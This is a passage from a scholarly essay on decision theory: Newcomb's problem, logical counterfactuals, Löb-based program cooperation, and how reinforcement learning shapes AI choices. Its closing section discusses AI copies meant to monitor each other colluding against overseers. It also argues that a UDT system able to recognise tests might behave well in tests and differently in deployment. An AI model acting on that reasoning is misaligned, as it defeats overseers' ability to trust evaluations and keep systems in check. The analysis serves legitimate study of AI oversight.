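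The players in the public goods game needn't all be equally alike. Full contribution is stable if each player's similarities to the others add up to at least n/α − 1. With three players and α at 1.5, the threshold is 1, so a player with one exact copy meets it even if the other player is a stranger. But the condition has to hold for everyone. If two players are copies and the third resembles neither, the third will keep her unit, so full contribution is not an equilibrium.

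### Copies with different prompts, memories or roles

Kundu and colleagues say that an exact copy of an AI system built on a large language model needs the same model, quantization (how coarsely the computer rounds the model's numbers), surrounding software and prompt. Such copies will be rare when different customers run the system for different purposes. Even exact copies may act differently if each chooses its words partly at random.

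Many differences between copies don't matter, however. Oesterheld imagines near-copies of a person, one of whom has forgotten a childhood memory while another is better at basketball. One reads the rules of the game in Times New Roman and another in Arial. They will very probably still make the same choice, because these differences don't affect their reasoning about the game.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about agents with different names and interests. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. If each replaces the name with "I", they may be doing the same calculation. Only the part of the computation that settles the choice has to match. Yudkowsky and Soares add that imperfections in a predictor's model weaken the dependence between the forecast and the choice but don't remove it.

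Prompts can easily lead two agents running the same model to reason differently about whether to cooperate, for example if one customer asks for caution and another for the highest possible profit. Two different models may also reach the same conclusion because they have learned the same argument. Sharing a model is therefore only indirect evidence that two agents will make a particular decision the same way. When agents do reason the same way, they will also make the same mistakes in that reasoning.

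A difference in memory can also stop one agent's choice from being evidence about the others', especially if that agent has learned what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of forecasts tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so an evidential chooser defects. Nearly all of the players defect because the worker has told everyone much the same thing, and they would have done better without the forecasts. A UDT agent could avoid this by keeping to the policy that looked best before she heard the forecast, as long as the others reasoned the same way.

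Agents with different roles may have no acts in common. If one copy is buying a car and another is selling it, the sixth step has no obvious meaning, since they can't both lower the asking price. They can still follow the same policy, such as being honest about what the car is worth to them. UDT allows for this by choosing one policy that assigns an action to each role. The similarity equilibrium would have to be extended to cover such cases, because its definition requires every player to have the same options.

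### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld extends the argument to intelligent beings whom we will never meet. He argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain a huge number of them, and that some must reason about decisions much as we do. If an agent's choice is evidence about what they will choose, she may have reason to help them achieve their goals, since this makes it more likely that they are helping with hers.

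In his example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering has already removed most of it around her. She can continue and gain 1 unit by her own standards, or create a flourishing society that is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Both are better off if each helps the other. He concludes that agents who reason this way should all pursue the same compromise, a weighted sum of their goals.

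Our correlation with any one of these agents may be tiny. He supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, and that our cooperating makes each of the others 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of these correlated agents, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. As in the game with letters, having many agents makes up for the weak correlations because the benefits from each cooperator add up.

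He doesn't think this amounts to betting on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, there will almost certainly be many blue balls. In the same way, a small effect on each of a billion agents would almost certainly add up to a large one.

The main objection to this argument is that our decisions may correlate only with those of our close copies. Close copies would mostly share our values and already be pursuing our goals, so we would gain little by making a deal with them. The argument works only if there are agents who make decisions the way we do but want different things.

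Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is compatible with almost any set of values. An agent can follow EDT, for instance, whether she cares about suffering, art or money. He admits that firm conclusions are hard to draw without an agreed theory of how decisions correlate.

His reply shows that such agents are possible, but it gives little evidence of how strongly their choices are linked to ours. Two agents who both follow EDT may still disagree about whether this argument is sound, in which case one's cooperation is poor evidence of the other's. A TDT agent would also want to know that the two agents share a computation, not just a tendency to reach similar conclusions. The 1% figure is an illustration, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. If the link doesn't exist, it is missing for all billion agents, so their number doesn't reduce the risk of wrongly assuming it.

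## What it means for a fixed program to have chosen otherwise

An agent who follows TDT, UDT or FDT compares what would happen if her computation gave different outputs. But a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. If it returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168 rather than 669,186. A statement of what would follow from such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed account of which logical counterfactuals are true.

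An ordinary counterfactual such as "If I had taken the train, I would have been late" is easier to make sense of because it describes a world that could have existed. But supposing that a fixed program gives an output other than the one it actually gives leads to a contradiction, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent who in fact cooperates could therefore prove both that defecting would make her rich and that it would make her poor.

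Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of what it means for a fixed program to have chosen otherwise FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They wanted an operation that would take any logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which it was true, but they didn't know how to define one. Their formula instead assumes a finished graph, and they admit that "it is not yet clear how to construct such a thing", or whether Pearl's methods could ever do it satisfactorily.

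They also considered avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the function she really uses. If she imagines changing only her own function, the forecast stays the same and she takes both boxes. To reach the answer that Yudkowsky and Soares want, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her real function as though it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

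### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows that the difficulty arises even without predictors or copies. An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, EDT can't give a value to taking the $5, because the formula would have to divide zero by zero. *Embedded Agency* points out that a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own code is always certain what it will do, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including the truth about what its code will do.

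An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that has its own source code and that of its surroundings, which simply pay out whichever sum it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the program finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes the $10.

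This can go wrong because of the following statement, P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." Suppose the program finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

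A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles whether P is provable. If any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Suppose that L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable, and these two results give a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable. We assumed that the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true, so it can also prove that if L is provable, P is true. This statement is L, so the system has proved L, and P follows.

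The program knows its own code, so it can work through the same reasoning about itself. Given enough time, it proves P and takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a "spurious proof". The proof contains no error, since "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense when the program never takes the $10. But the proof is useless as a guide to action, and further thought won't correct it.

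### Attempts to block the bad proof

The program's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. Suppose that it instead accepts any proof that settles both payoffs, and then takes the larger sum. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each choice pays what it seems to pay. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the program's surroundings become more complicated. A genuine proof does get longer, because it has to account for the complications, so the program may find a spurious one first.

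A participant in the online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes another remedy, the "chicken rule", under which the program takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5. If its logic proves only true statements, the program can never prove in advance that it will take the $5, because the proof would make it take the $10. It therefore can't conclude that the $10 is worthless from the fact that it won't take it. The rule works by preventing the program from predicting its choice, but it doesn't explain what would follow from the option that the program rejects.

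Doubt about the outside world often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. If it thinks only damaged hardware could make it choose differently, it will also expect the damage to have other effects, as in the cosmic-ray case from the first section.

An agent could also occasionally try each option at random and learn from the results. After enough rounds it would know that taking the $10 yields $10. *Embedded Agency* gives a case in which an agent learns the wrong lesson this way. The agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. She may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare random event, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If stealing were its normal behaviour, she wouldn't hire it. The agent steals only unpredictably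 in its random trials, so they don't show what would happen if it stole predictably.

### How the same theorem helps programs to cooperate

Löb's theorem can also lead to a good result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code and then play a single round. Its "FairBot" is more flexible than the CliqueBot from the first section, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the logic it uses is sound, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

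When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for a proof about the other, and it isn't obvious whether either will find one. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot likewise cooperates, so A is true.
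3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. The programs' formal system can prove step 3 from their code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. This outcome depends on which act requires a proof. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, then by the same argument both would defect.

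The two FairBots can have different code and even use different formal systems, as long as those systems share enough logic for the argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why a pair of FairBots is also an equilibrium. With the payoffs from the first section, each player gets 3. A player who submitted a different program could get 5 only by defecting against a cooperator, and FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that defects against it.

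FairBot also cooperates with "CooperateBot", a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste. They compare it to infecting your friends with a cold to repay the virus for "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse.

Their improved program, "PrudentBot", cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against "DefectBot", which always defects. The second condition is needed because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it can distinguish them only by how they treat DefectBot.

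PrudentBot looks for the proof about DefectBot in a slightly stronger logic, ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradictions. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the added assumption, which can't be proved within ordinary arithmetic.

From the results that Barasz and colleagues prove, we can work out what each program gets against each of the others:

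| Payoff to the program below | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No other program in the table does better than PrudentBot against any of these opponents. But no program is best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets 1 against it, and CooperateBot gets 3.

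Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may need impossibly long computations. A real program would also have to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

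These results don't fill the gap in FDT. FairBot follows a fixed rule about what to do when it finds a certain proof, and never computes what would happen if it gave a different output. The person who wrote the rule compared different programs from outside, where replacing one program with another involves no contradiction.

### Searching for two proofs at once

FairBot defects by default if it fails to find a proof. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) proposes a program without this default. The program would look for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and act on whichever it found first. The difficulty is deciding what these two sentences should mean.

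In this first attempt, the program searches for a proof that its opponent's cooperation is provable and for a proof that it will cooperate itself. It cooperates if it finds the first proof before the second, and defects if it finds the second before the first. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and with a copy of itself. But it could defect only if arithmetic contained a contradiction, so against DefectBot it searches forever. The author reported the attempt as a dead end.

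A second version, in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026), followed on December 3. The program again cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. It now defects if a proof that its opponent defects comes before any proof that the program itself does. This version does defect against DefectBot, and it still cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot. The author's software ran out of time on the match between two copies, but the AI model Claude found the missing step, and the rest of the argument followed from Löb's theorem.

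Unlike FairBot, the new program can reach either decision by finding a proof. But the author found the two conditions by brute force and offers no rationale for them. The conditions also apply only to the prisoner's dilemma, so they are not yet a general theory of choice.

### Whether logical counterfactuals exist

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, the LessWrong writer jessicata (2026) argues that FDT's missing part can't be supplied. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat but have no way to do it.

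jessicata starts with a mathematical theory that can reason about computer programs. If a program stops and returns an output, the theory can prove that it does. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program stops when it really runs forever, or that it returns something other than its real output. If the program does stop, supposing a different output contradicts something that the theory can prove. FDT needs suppositions of this kind, because an agent has to evaluate the acts that its decision function doesn't return.

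jessicata concludes that these counterfactuals don't exist, that the problem of finding them is not well posed, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. The argument concerns the 2017 formula. It isn't directed at TDT, UDT or an evidential theory that applies to logical facts.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even when that would probably be a contradiction. An FDT agent has an easier task because it only needs to know things like how a forecast would change if its decision were different, which people seem to work out fairly well.

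I think the comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false wants to reach a contradiction, because that proves the conjecture. An FDT agent has to stop before it reaches one, and its conclusions may depend on where it stops. Still, people's success with everyday predictions suggests that some useful method exists, even if it isn't the one in the formula.

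One possible method is to leave the decision-maker out of the model. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a robot that launches pizzas through the asteroid belt. A customer sues because his pizza took an hour. He simulates a launch at a different speed and angle, and the pizza arrives in 15 minutes. The robot objects that an accurate simulation would include the robot itself, which was programmed to choose the long route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation because every robot in the business leaves itself out of the simulations it plans with. A robot that simulated its whole station would simulate itself starting another simulation, and so on until the memory ran out.

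Leaving the agent out of the model handles the pizza example and would also handle the $10 bill, but it works less well for Newcomb's problem. The model still contains the predictor's forecast of her choice, and she needs some other way to decide whether that forecast should change when she imagines choosing differently.

### Two meanings of "my algorithm"

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first part a "counterpossible". In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that FDT often doesn't need counterpossibles. He is a causal theorist, but for the sake of argument he accepts the advice that FDT is meant to give.

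Kocurek's argument depends on an ambiguity. Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7, and someone says, "If the winning number had been even, I would have won." She means that another number might have been drawn, not that 7 might have been even. Similarly, in "if my decision algorithm had chosen one box", the phrase "my decision algorithm" may refer to the particular function the agent runs, which could not have had a different output, or to whichever function she happened to be running, which could have been a different one. Kocurek holds that the second reading still leads her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, to smoke in the lesion problem and to stay in Damascus when Death is coming.

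The second reading suits people because they don't know exactly how they make decisions, but it may not suit an AI system that has read its own source code. If the system stays certain that it runs a particular function while supposing that the function's output is different, the two readings are equivalent and it is again supposing something impossible. FDT's creators had such systems in mind from the start.

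Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even then. He first answers a worry that Schwarz raised in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that impossible suppositions could break the laws of probability. If an agent supposes that a statement is both true and false, she seems to assign probability 1 to both the statement and its negation, though the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" may mean one thing in the agent's reasoning and another in the theorist's description of her, and that the laws of probability need to hold only for the theorist's "not".

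He then suggests that an agent can understand an impossible supposition by changing what its words mean. The agent looks for an interpretation that makes the supposition true and asks whether it also makes the conclusion true. He admits that there are a vast number of interpretations and that which ones are reasonable depends on the context. This account shows how impossible suppositions could make sense, but an agent can't use it to work out whether a particular forecast would have been different.

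The 2020 post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes that an agent considering another act should imagine having different source code, which is close to Kocurek's second reading. The simplest change would be to the code's output in the present situation and nothing else. The consequences then seem to me to depend on when the change takes place. A change made before a predictor reads the code or someone copies it also changes the forecast or the copy, but a later change does not. If two programmers independently wrote equivalent programs, changing one would never change the other, although TDT would link them.

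### Which processes run the same algorithm

An agent who could evaluate logical counterfactuals would still need to know where her algorithm runs. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), accept that a full version of FDT needs accounts of both logical counterfactuals and similarity between algorithms. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that there may be no fact about whether two algorithms are similar.

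MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the calculators run different algorithms, but if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Physically, each machine just lights up in certain patterns, and MacAskill holds that only our interpretation of those patterns determines which algorithm it runs. If so, FDT's advice could depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

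The calculators themselves may not be a serious problem for FDT, because two outputs can be logically dependent without being identical. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would change, whatever the minus sign means. An agent who knows how the displays correspond can account for both without deciding whether the algorithms are "the same".

The objection is stronger when the resemblance is loose. With a complicated enough interpretation, almost any physical process could be said to match an agent's reasoning. A defender of FDT can insist on simple interpretations, but there is no agreed standard of simplicity. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes the whole problem of logical counterfactuals as working out which processes depend on which others in this sense. On that view, MacAskill's and jessicata's objections both concern the lack of a way to work this out.

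If a supposed twin is often observed to choose differently, it was a mistake to treat the two agents as one. But a record of agreement doesn't show why the agents agree, as with the two shops' pricing programs, and applying TDT or FDT requires knowing why.

### Relying on the agent's own uncertainty

Perhaps the agent doesn't need impossible worlds. Before the observer of the two calculators does the multiplication, she can suppose that the answer is 669,168 and infer that both displays will show it. That answer is wrong, but the supposition stays useful until she learns the real product. An agent who is still deciding is in a similar position. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls one version of this idea "counterfactual nonrealism". On this view, the alternatives are just the agent's uncertainty about her own act, combined with her belief that she controls it.

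This explains how people can deliberate in a deterministic world. It also explains why the five-and-ten agent goes wrong, which reasons about its own choice so thoroughly that no alternatives remain. The chicken rule could preserve the uncertainty the agent needs. But an uncertain agent can still have unreasonable expectations, as the agent that fears damaged hardware does.

The approach also brings the theory closer to EDT. If an agent asks what she should expect on learning that her function returns "one box", she is treating the output as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that works this way, but they couldn't define it because they had no account of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences. An agent's uncertainty might provide those probabilities. But her output may then be evidence about many facts that don't depend on it, and she can't tell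 from the probabilities alone which facts do. I think this is the most promising of the replies, but its supporters would have to find another way to distinguish the predictor from the gene.

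## From a theory of rational choice to predictions about AI systems

A decision theory specifies how an agent ought to choose, but an AI system may choose differently. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates the question of which theory we want an AI system to follow from the question of which theory, if any, describes how an existing design behaves. A forecast such as "copies of this system will cooperate" depends on the answer to the second question.

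Such a forecast requires knowing what the system believes and wants. A system that doubts the predictor's record may take both boxes under any of the theories, and one that cares about its copies' payoffs may cooperate with them even under CDT. The forecast also requires a reason to think that the system follows the theory. The system might have rewritten itself to follow it, its training might have rewarded the behaviour the theory recommends, or it might have worked out that the theory is correct.

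### Rewriting itself

A CDT agent that expects others to copy or predict it has a reason to stop following CDT beforehand. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation*, Oesterheld gives an example based on the game with the letters C and D. A woman learns that someone will copy her tonight, and that tomorrow she will play against 19 of her copies for a thousand times the usual stakes. If she hypnotizes herself before the copying so that she will cooperate, her copies will cooperate too, and each player will get $38,000 instead of $5,000. CDT therefore recommends the hypnosis.

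An AI system could write a general commitment of this kind into its own code or a successor's. The resulting rule resembles UDT but applies to fewer cases.

Suppose a CDT system rewrites itself on Monday, becoming what people call "Son-of-CDT". A predictor who scans it on Tuesday sees the new code, so the rewrite causes a favourable forecast and the system will take one box. A predictor who scanned it on Sunday has the old code, and nothing that happens on Monday can change that scan. The system will therefore take both boxes in that predictor's game, even if the game takes place years later. dxu, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that this is true even if the predictor could foresee the rewrite.

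*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how someone could exploit this. A researcher steals an AI system's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After the theft, and before he decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. Under CDT, it reasons as follows:

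1. The researcher's forecast depends on the stolen code, which the system can no longer affect.
2. If he forecasts a refusal, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite makes no difference.
3. If he forecasts payment, he will release the virus. The system then loses $100 million if it can still pay, and $150 million if it has rewritten itself.
4. So the rewrite can only do harm.

If the system is sure the demand is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because a total loss of $149 million is better than one of $150 million. The researcher can work this out from the stolen code, so he releases the virus. A UDT system would accept the rewrite, because it expects the researcher to foresee that choice too. Rewriting itself earlier wouldn't protect a CDT system from someone who has its first version, since it can't rewrite itself before it exists.

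The rewritten system also ignores some correlations that arise later. Suppose that on Wednesday the system and a rival company's system read the same book and start to reason alike. Monday's rewrite has no effect on what the rival does, so CDT gave the system no reason to plan on cooperating with it. The same is true of the distant civilizations in Oesterheld's argument.

| The other party | CDT system that rewrote itself on Monday | UDT system |
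|---|---|---|
| Predictor who scans it on Tuesday | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Predictor who scanned it on Sunday | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Copy made on Tuesday | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy made on Sunday | Defects | Cooperates |
| Unrelated system that reasons alike | Defects | Cooperates if their choices are logically dependent |

The decision theory the system adopts also depends on the situations it expects to face. If it expected someone to pay a fortune to followers of alphabetical decision theory, it might adopt that theory instead. The self-modification argument therefore supports only the prediction that a CDT system that can rewrite itself, and foresees ordinary predictors and copies, will one-box and cooperate when the scan or the copying happens after the rewrite.

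### What training rewards

Most AI systems get their behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and becomes more likely to repeat the acts that earned high rewards. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner that repeats whatever preceded high rewards in similar problems ends up following EDT. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, this learner comes to take one box without any reasoning about what caused the money to be there. In an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and learned to take the act with the highest expected utility.

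The result can change if the predictor knows only how likely the learner is to pick each act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments that respond to a learner's policy, including these probabilities, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They consider this realistic for AI because someone with a program's source code may know the probabilities without knowing how each random draw will turn out.

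In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds 5 and box B holds 10 or nothing. If the learner takes one box with probability x, box B is full with probability x, whatever the learner then does. The expected rewards are:

One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

Average over its choices: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The average is highest when x is 1, because the learner then gets 10 every time. But a learner that estimates the value of each act separately will find that taking both boxes is always worth 5 more. As it takes both more often, box B is full less often, and the learner ends up with 5. Occasional experiments with taking one box don't correct this, because by then box B is nearly always empty.

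Bell and colleagues study learners that keep trying every act, estimate the acts' values accurately in the long run, and eventually almost always pick the act that looks best. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which here means that no act would earn more than the ones it takes, given that it follows that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, this amounts to a Nash equilibrium. So if two copies learn the prisoner's dilemma this way and settle on a policy, they will defect. They share the same probabilities but draw their acts separately, so when one experiments with cooperating, the other usually still defects.

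Copies can also settle on a poor outcome even when their interests coincide. Suppose each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because a copy that tries A while the other chooses B gets nothing. Other learners never settle. If Death can read the learner's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose Damascus and Aleppo equally often. A learner that always goes to the city that looks safer, apart from rare experiments, can't do this, and the city it prefers keeps changing.

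Small changes to the set-up can make the learner one-box again. If the predictor forecasts the act itself and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, box B is usually empty when the learner takes both boxes, so it learns to take one. A learner that scores whole policies instead of separate acts will also find that one-boxing is best. And a learner that starts by taking one box and soon stops experimenting may never discover that taking both would pay more.

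The behaviour that training produces can also depend on who assigns the rewards and what they see. Oesterheld's 2019 paper compares two overseers in Newcomb's problem. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and rewards it accordingly, the agent's own theory determines what it does. The other overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate its value. An overseer who follows EDT scores taking one box higher, while one who follows CDT scores taking both higher. The agent then gets the best score by doing what the overseer's theory recommends, whichever theory it follows itself. So if people train a system by grading its answers to stories about Newcomb's problem, it will probably learn the graders' theory. Oesterheld leaves open which theory describes current reinforcement learning.

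Large language models complicate matters because they learn to predict text before they are trained with reinforcement learning. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealized agents that keep predicting everything, including their own actions. If such an agent learns that it will cooperate, it becomes more confident that a similar agent will too. It therefore reasons as EDT recommends and cooperates with an exact copy. Agents may be similar because they share a base model, or because separate systems found similar solutions to the same task.

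The most idealized of these agents expects other agents to be somewhat like itself, even before it has met any. It gives a higher prior probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs. No real system could do all of its calculations, but Meulemans and colleagues think it is a useful model of AI agents built on large predictive models.

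These results lead to conflicting predictions about copies of one language model. Trial and error with separate random draws favours defection, while self-prediction favours cooperation. A language model's training combines prediction with trial and error, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect will be stronger, and researchers have had to test the models.

### Infra-Bayesian agents and Newcomb's problem

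In a comment on LessWrong, Kosoy argues that the usual approach to decision theory is confused because it separates the choice of a theory from learning a model of the world. A causal graph, for instance, is useful only to an agent that can learn one. Kosoy helped develop an alternative called infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat several hypotheses as possible without giving them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst of them.

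Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind and ran it on Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1, and box B held $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. The predictor read p and, with accuracy α, forecast one-boxing with this probability:

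p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's expected winnings were therefore:

10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. This threshold agrees with Lewis's formula for prizes in a ratio of ten to one. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected payoff is $9 for always taking one box and $2 for always taking both. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

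Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents" on this problem, but they didn't run any classical agent on it. They argue that a CDT agent would take both boxes, and accept that an EDT agent would take one. They also gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With only one possible environment, the worst-case expected value is the same as the ordinary expected value. The agent seems to have taken one box because its program compared whole policies, as UDT does, and treated the forecast as dependent on them. The experiment shows that people can build a one-boxer, but not that training would produce one.

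They did run classical learners on other tasks. In one, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that did so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The classical agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best policy's.

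| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Classical | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Classical | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Classical | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Preparing for the worst protected the agent from a badly mistaken prior, but considerably reduced its performance in worlds that were mostly safe. The task had no predictor or copy, so we can't infer from the results how classical learners behave in Newcomb's problem.

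### Whether capable systems will agree

Perhaps a sufficiently capable system will find the right decision theory by reasoning, much as capable mathematicians arrive at the same theorems. If so, we could predict its choices by working out the right theory ourselves, without knowing how it was trained.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that an intelligent system has an incentive to improve the way it makes decisions, but judges each improvement by the standards it already has. The CDT system refuses to protect itself against the researcher because the rewrite looks harmful by its own method of imagining the alternatives, not because it has miscalculated. Greater intelligence would only help it apply that method more accurately. This argument is strongest for a system with a fixed theory built in. A system that can question its own theory, as philosophers do, might be persuaded to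 give it up.

Some researchers also doubt that there is a right theory to find. Followers of CDT and UDT can agree on every fact about the transparent boxes, including who tends to leave richer, and still disagree about what is rational for someone who sees a full box. If no further fact settles the question, there is no answer for an intelligent system to discover, and different systems may keep whatever habits their training gave them. Even if there is an answer, a system may have to make important decisions before finding it, and skill at mathematics or programming doesn't guarantee skill at this kind of problem.

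It is easier to argue that designers will agree about what to build than that they will agree about what is rational. Designers who follow CDT and designers who follow UDT would both want a system to take one box if the predictor has not scanned it yet. Both would also build a program to cooperate if it was going to play against its own copies. But once the copies exist, a CDT designer who can change only one of them will make it defect.

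### Predictions and what would count against them

UDT is usually taken to make four predictions about systems that follow it. Each assumes that the system understands the situation and cares about the payoffs.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It takes one box. | It takes both boxes even though it believes that the predictor is accurate and that the forecast depends on its reasoning. |
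| It cooperates with copies of itself. | It defects against a player that it knows to be an exact copy with the same information. |
| It ignores threats from anyone who can foresee its answer. | It pays someone who would not have threatened it after forecasting a refusal. |
| It acts the same when people test it and when they deploy it. | It behaves differently once it recognizes a test, although it believes that its overseers can foresee what it will do in real use. |

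A system that passes such a test may still not follow UDT. An EDT agent also takes one box in the original problem, so a tester should try the transparent boxes and the chewing gum too. A system might cooperate with a copy because it is kind to everyone. To rule this out, the tester could tell the system that the other player is a stranger, keep everything else the same, and see whether it still cooperates. A CDT system that has rewritten itself may also take one box and refuse threats, so the tester would have to include a case where the predictor scanned it before the rewrite.

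The people overseeing AI systems don't always want copies to cooperate. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* warns that systems meant to keep each other in check might act together against their overseers.

The prediction about testing is the weakest of the four. In the blackmail case, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an updateless agent as acting as if it couldn't tell whether the virus was real or part of the blackmailer's forecast. A safety test can resemble such a forecast. If overseers can accurately predict how a system will behave in real use, and will deploy it only if they approve, a UDT system whose goals favor deployment has a reason to behave as they wish in real use. But a policy can assign different acts to different observations, so if the overseers rely only on test results and the system can recognize a test, UDT may recommend behaving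 well in tests and differently elsewhere.

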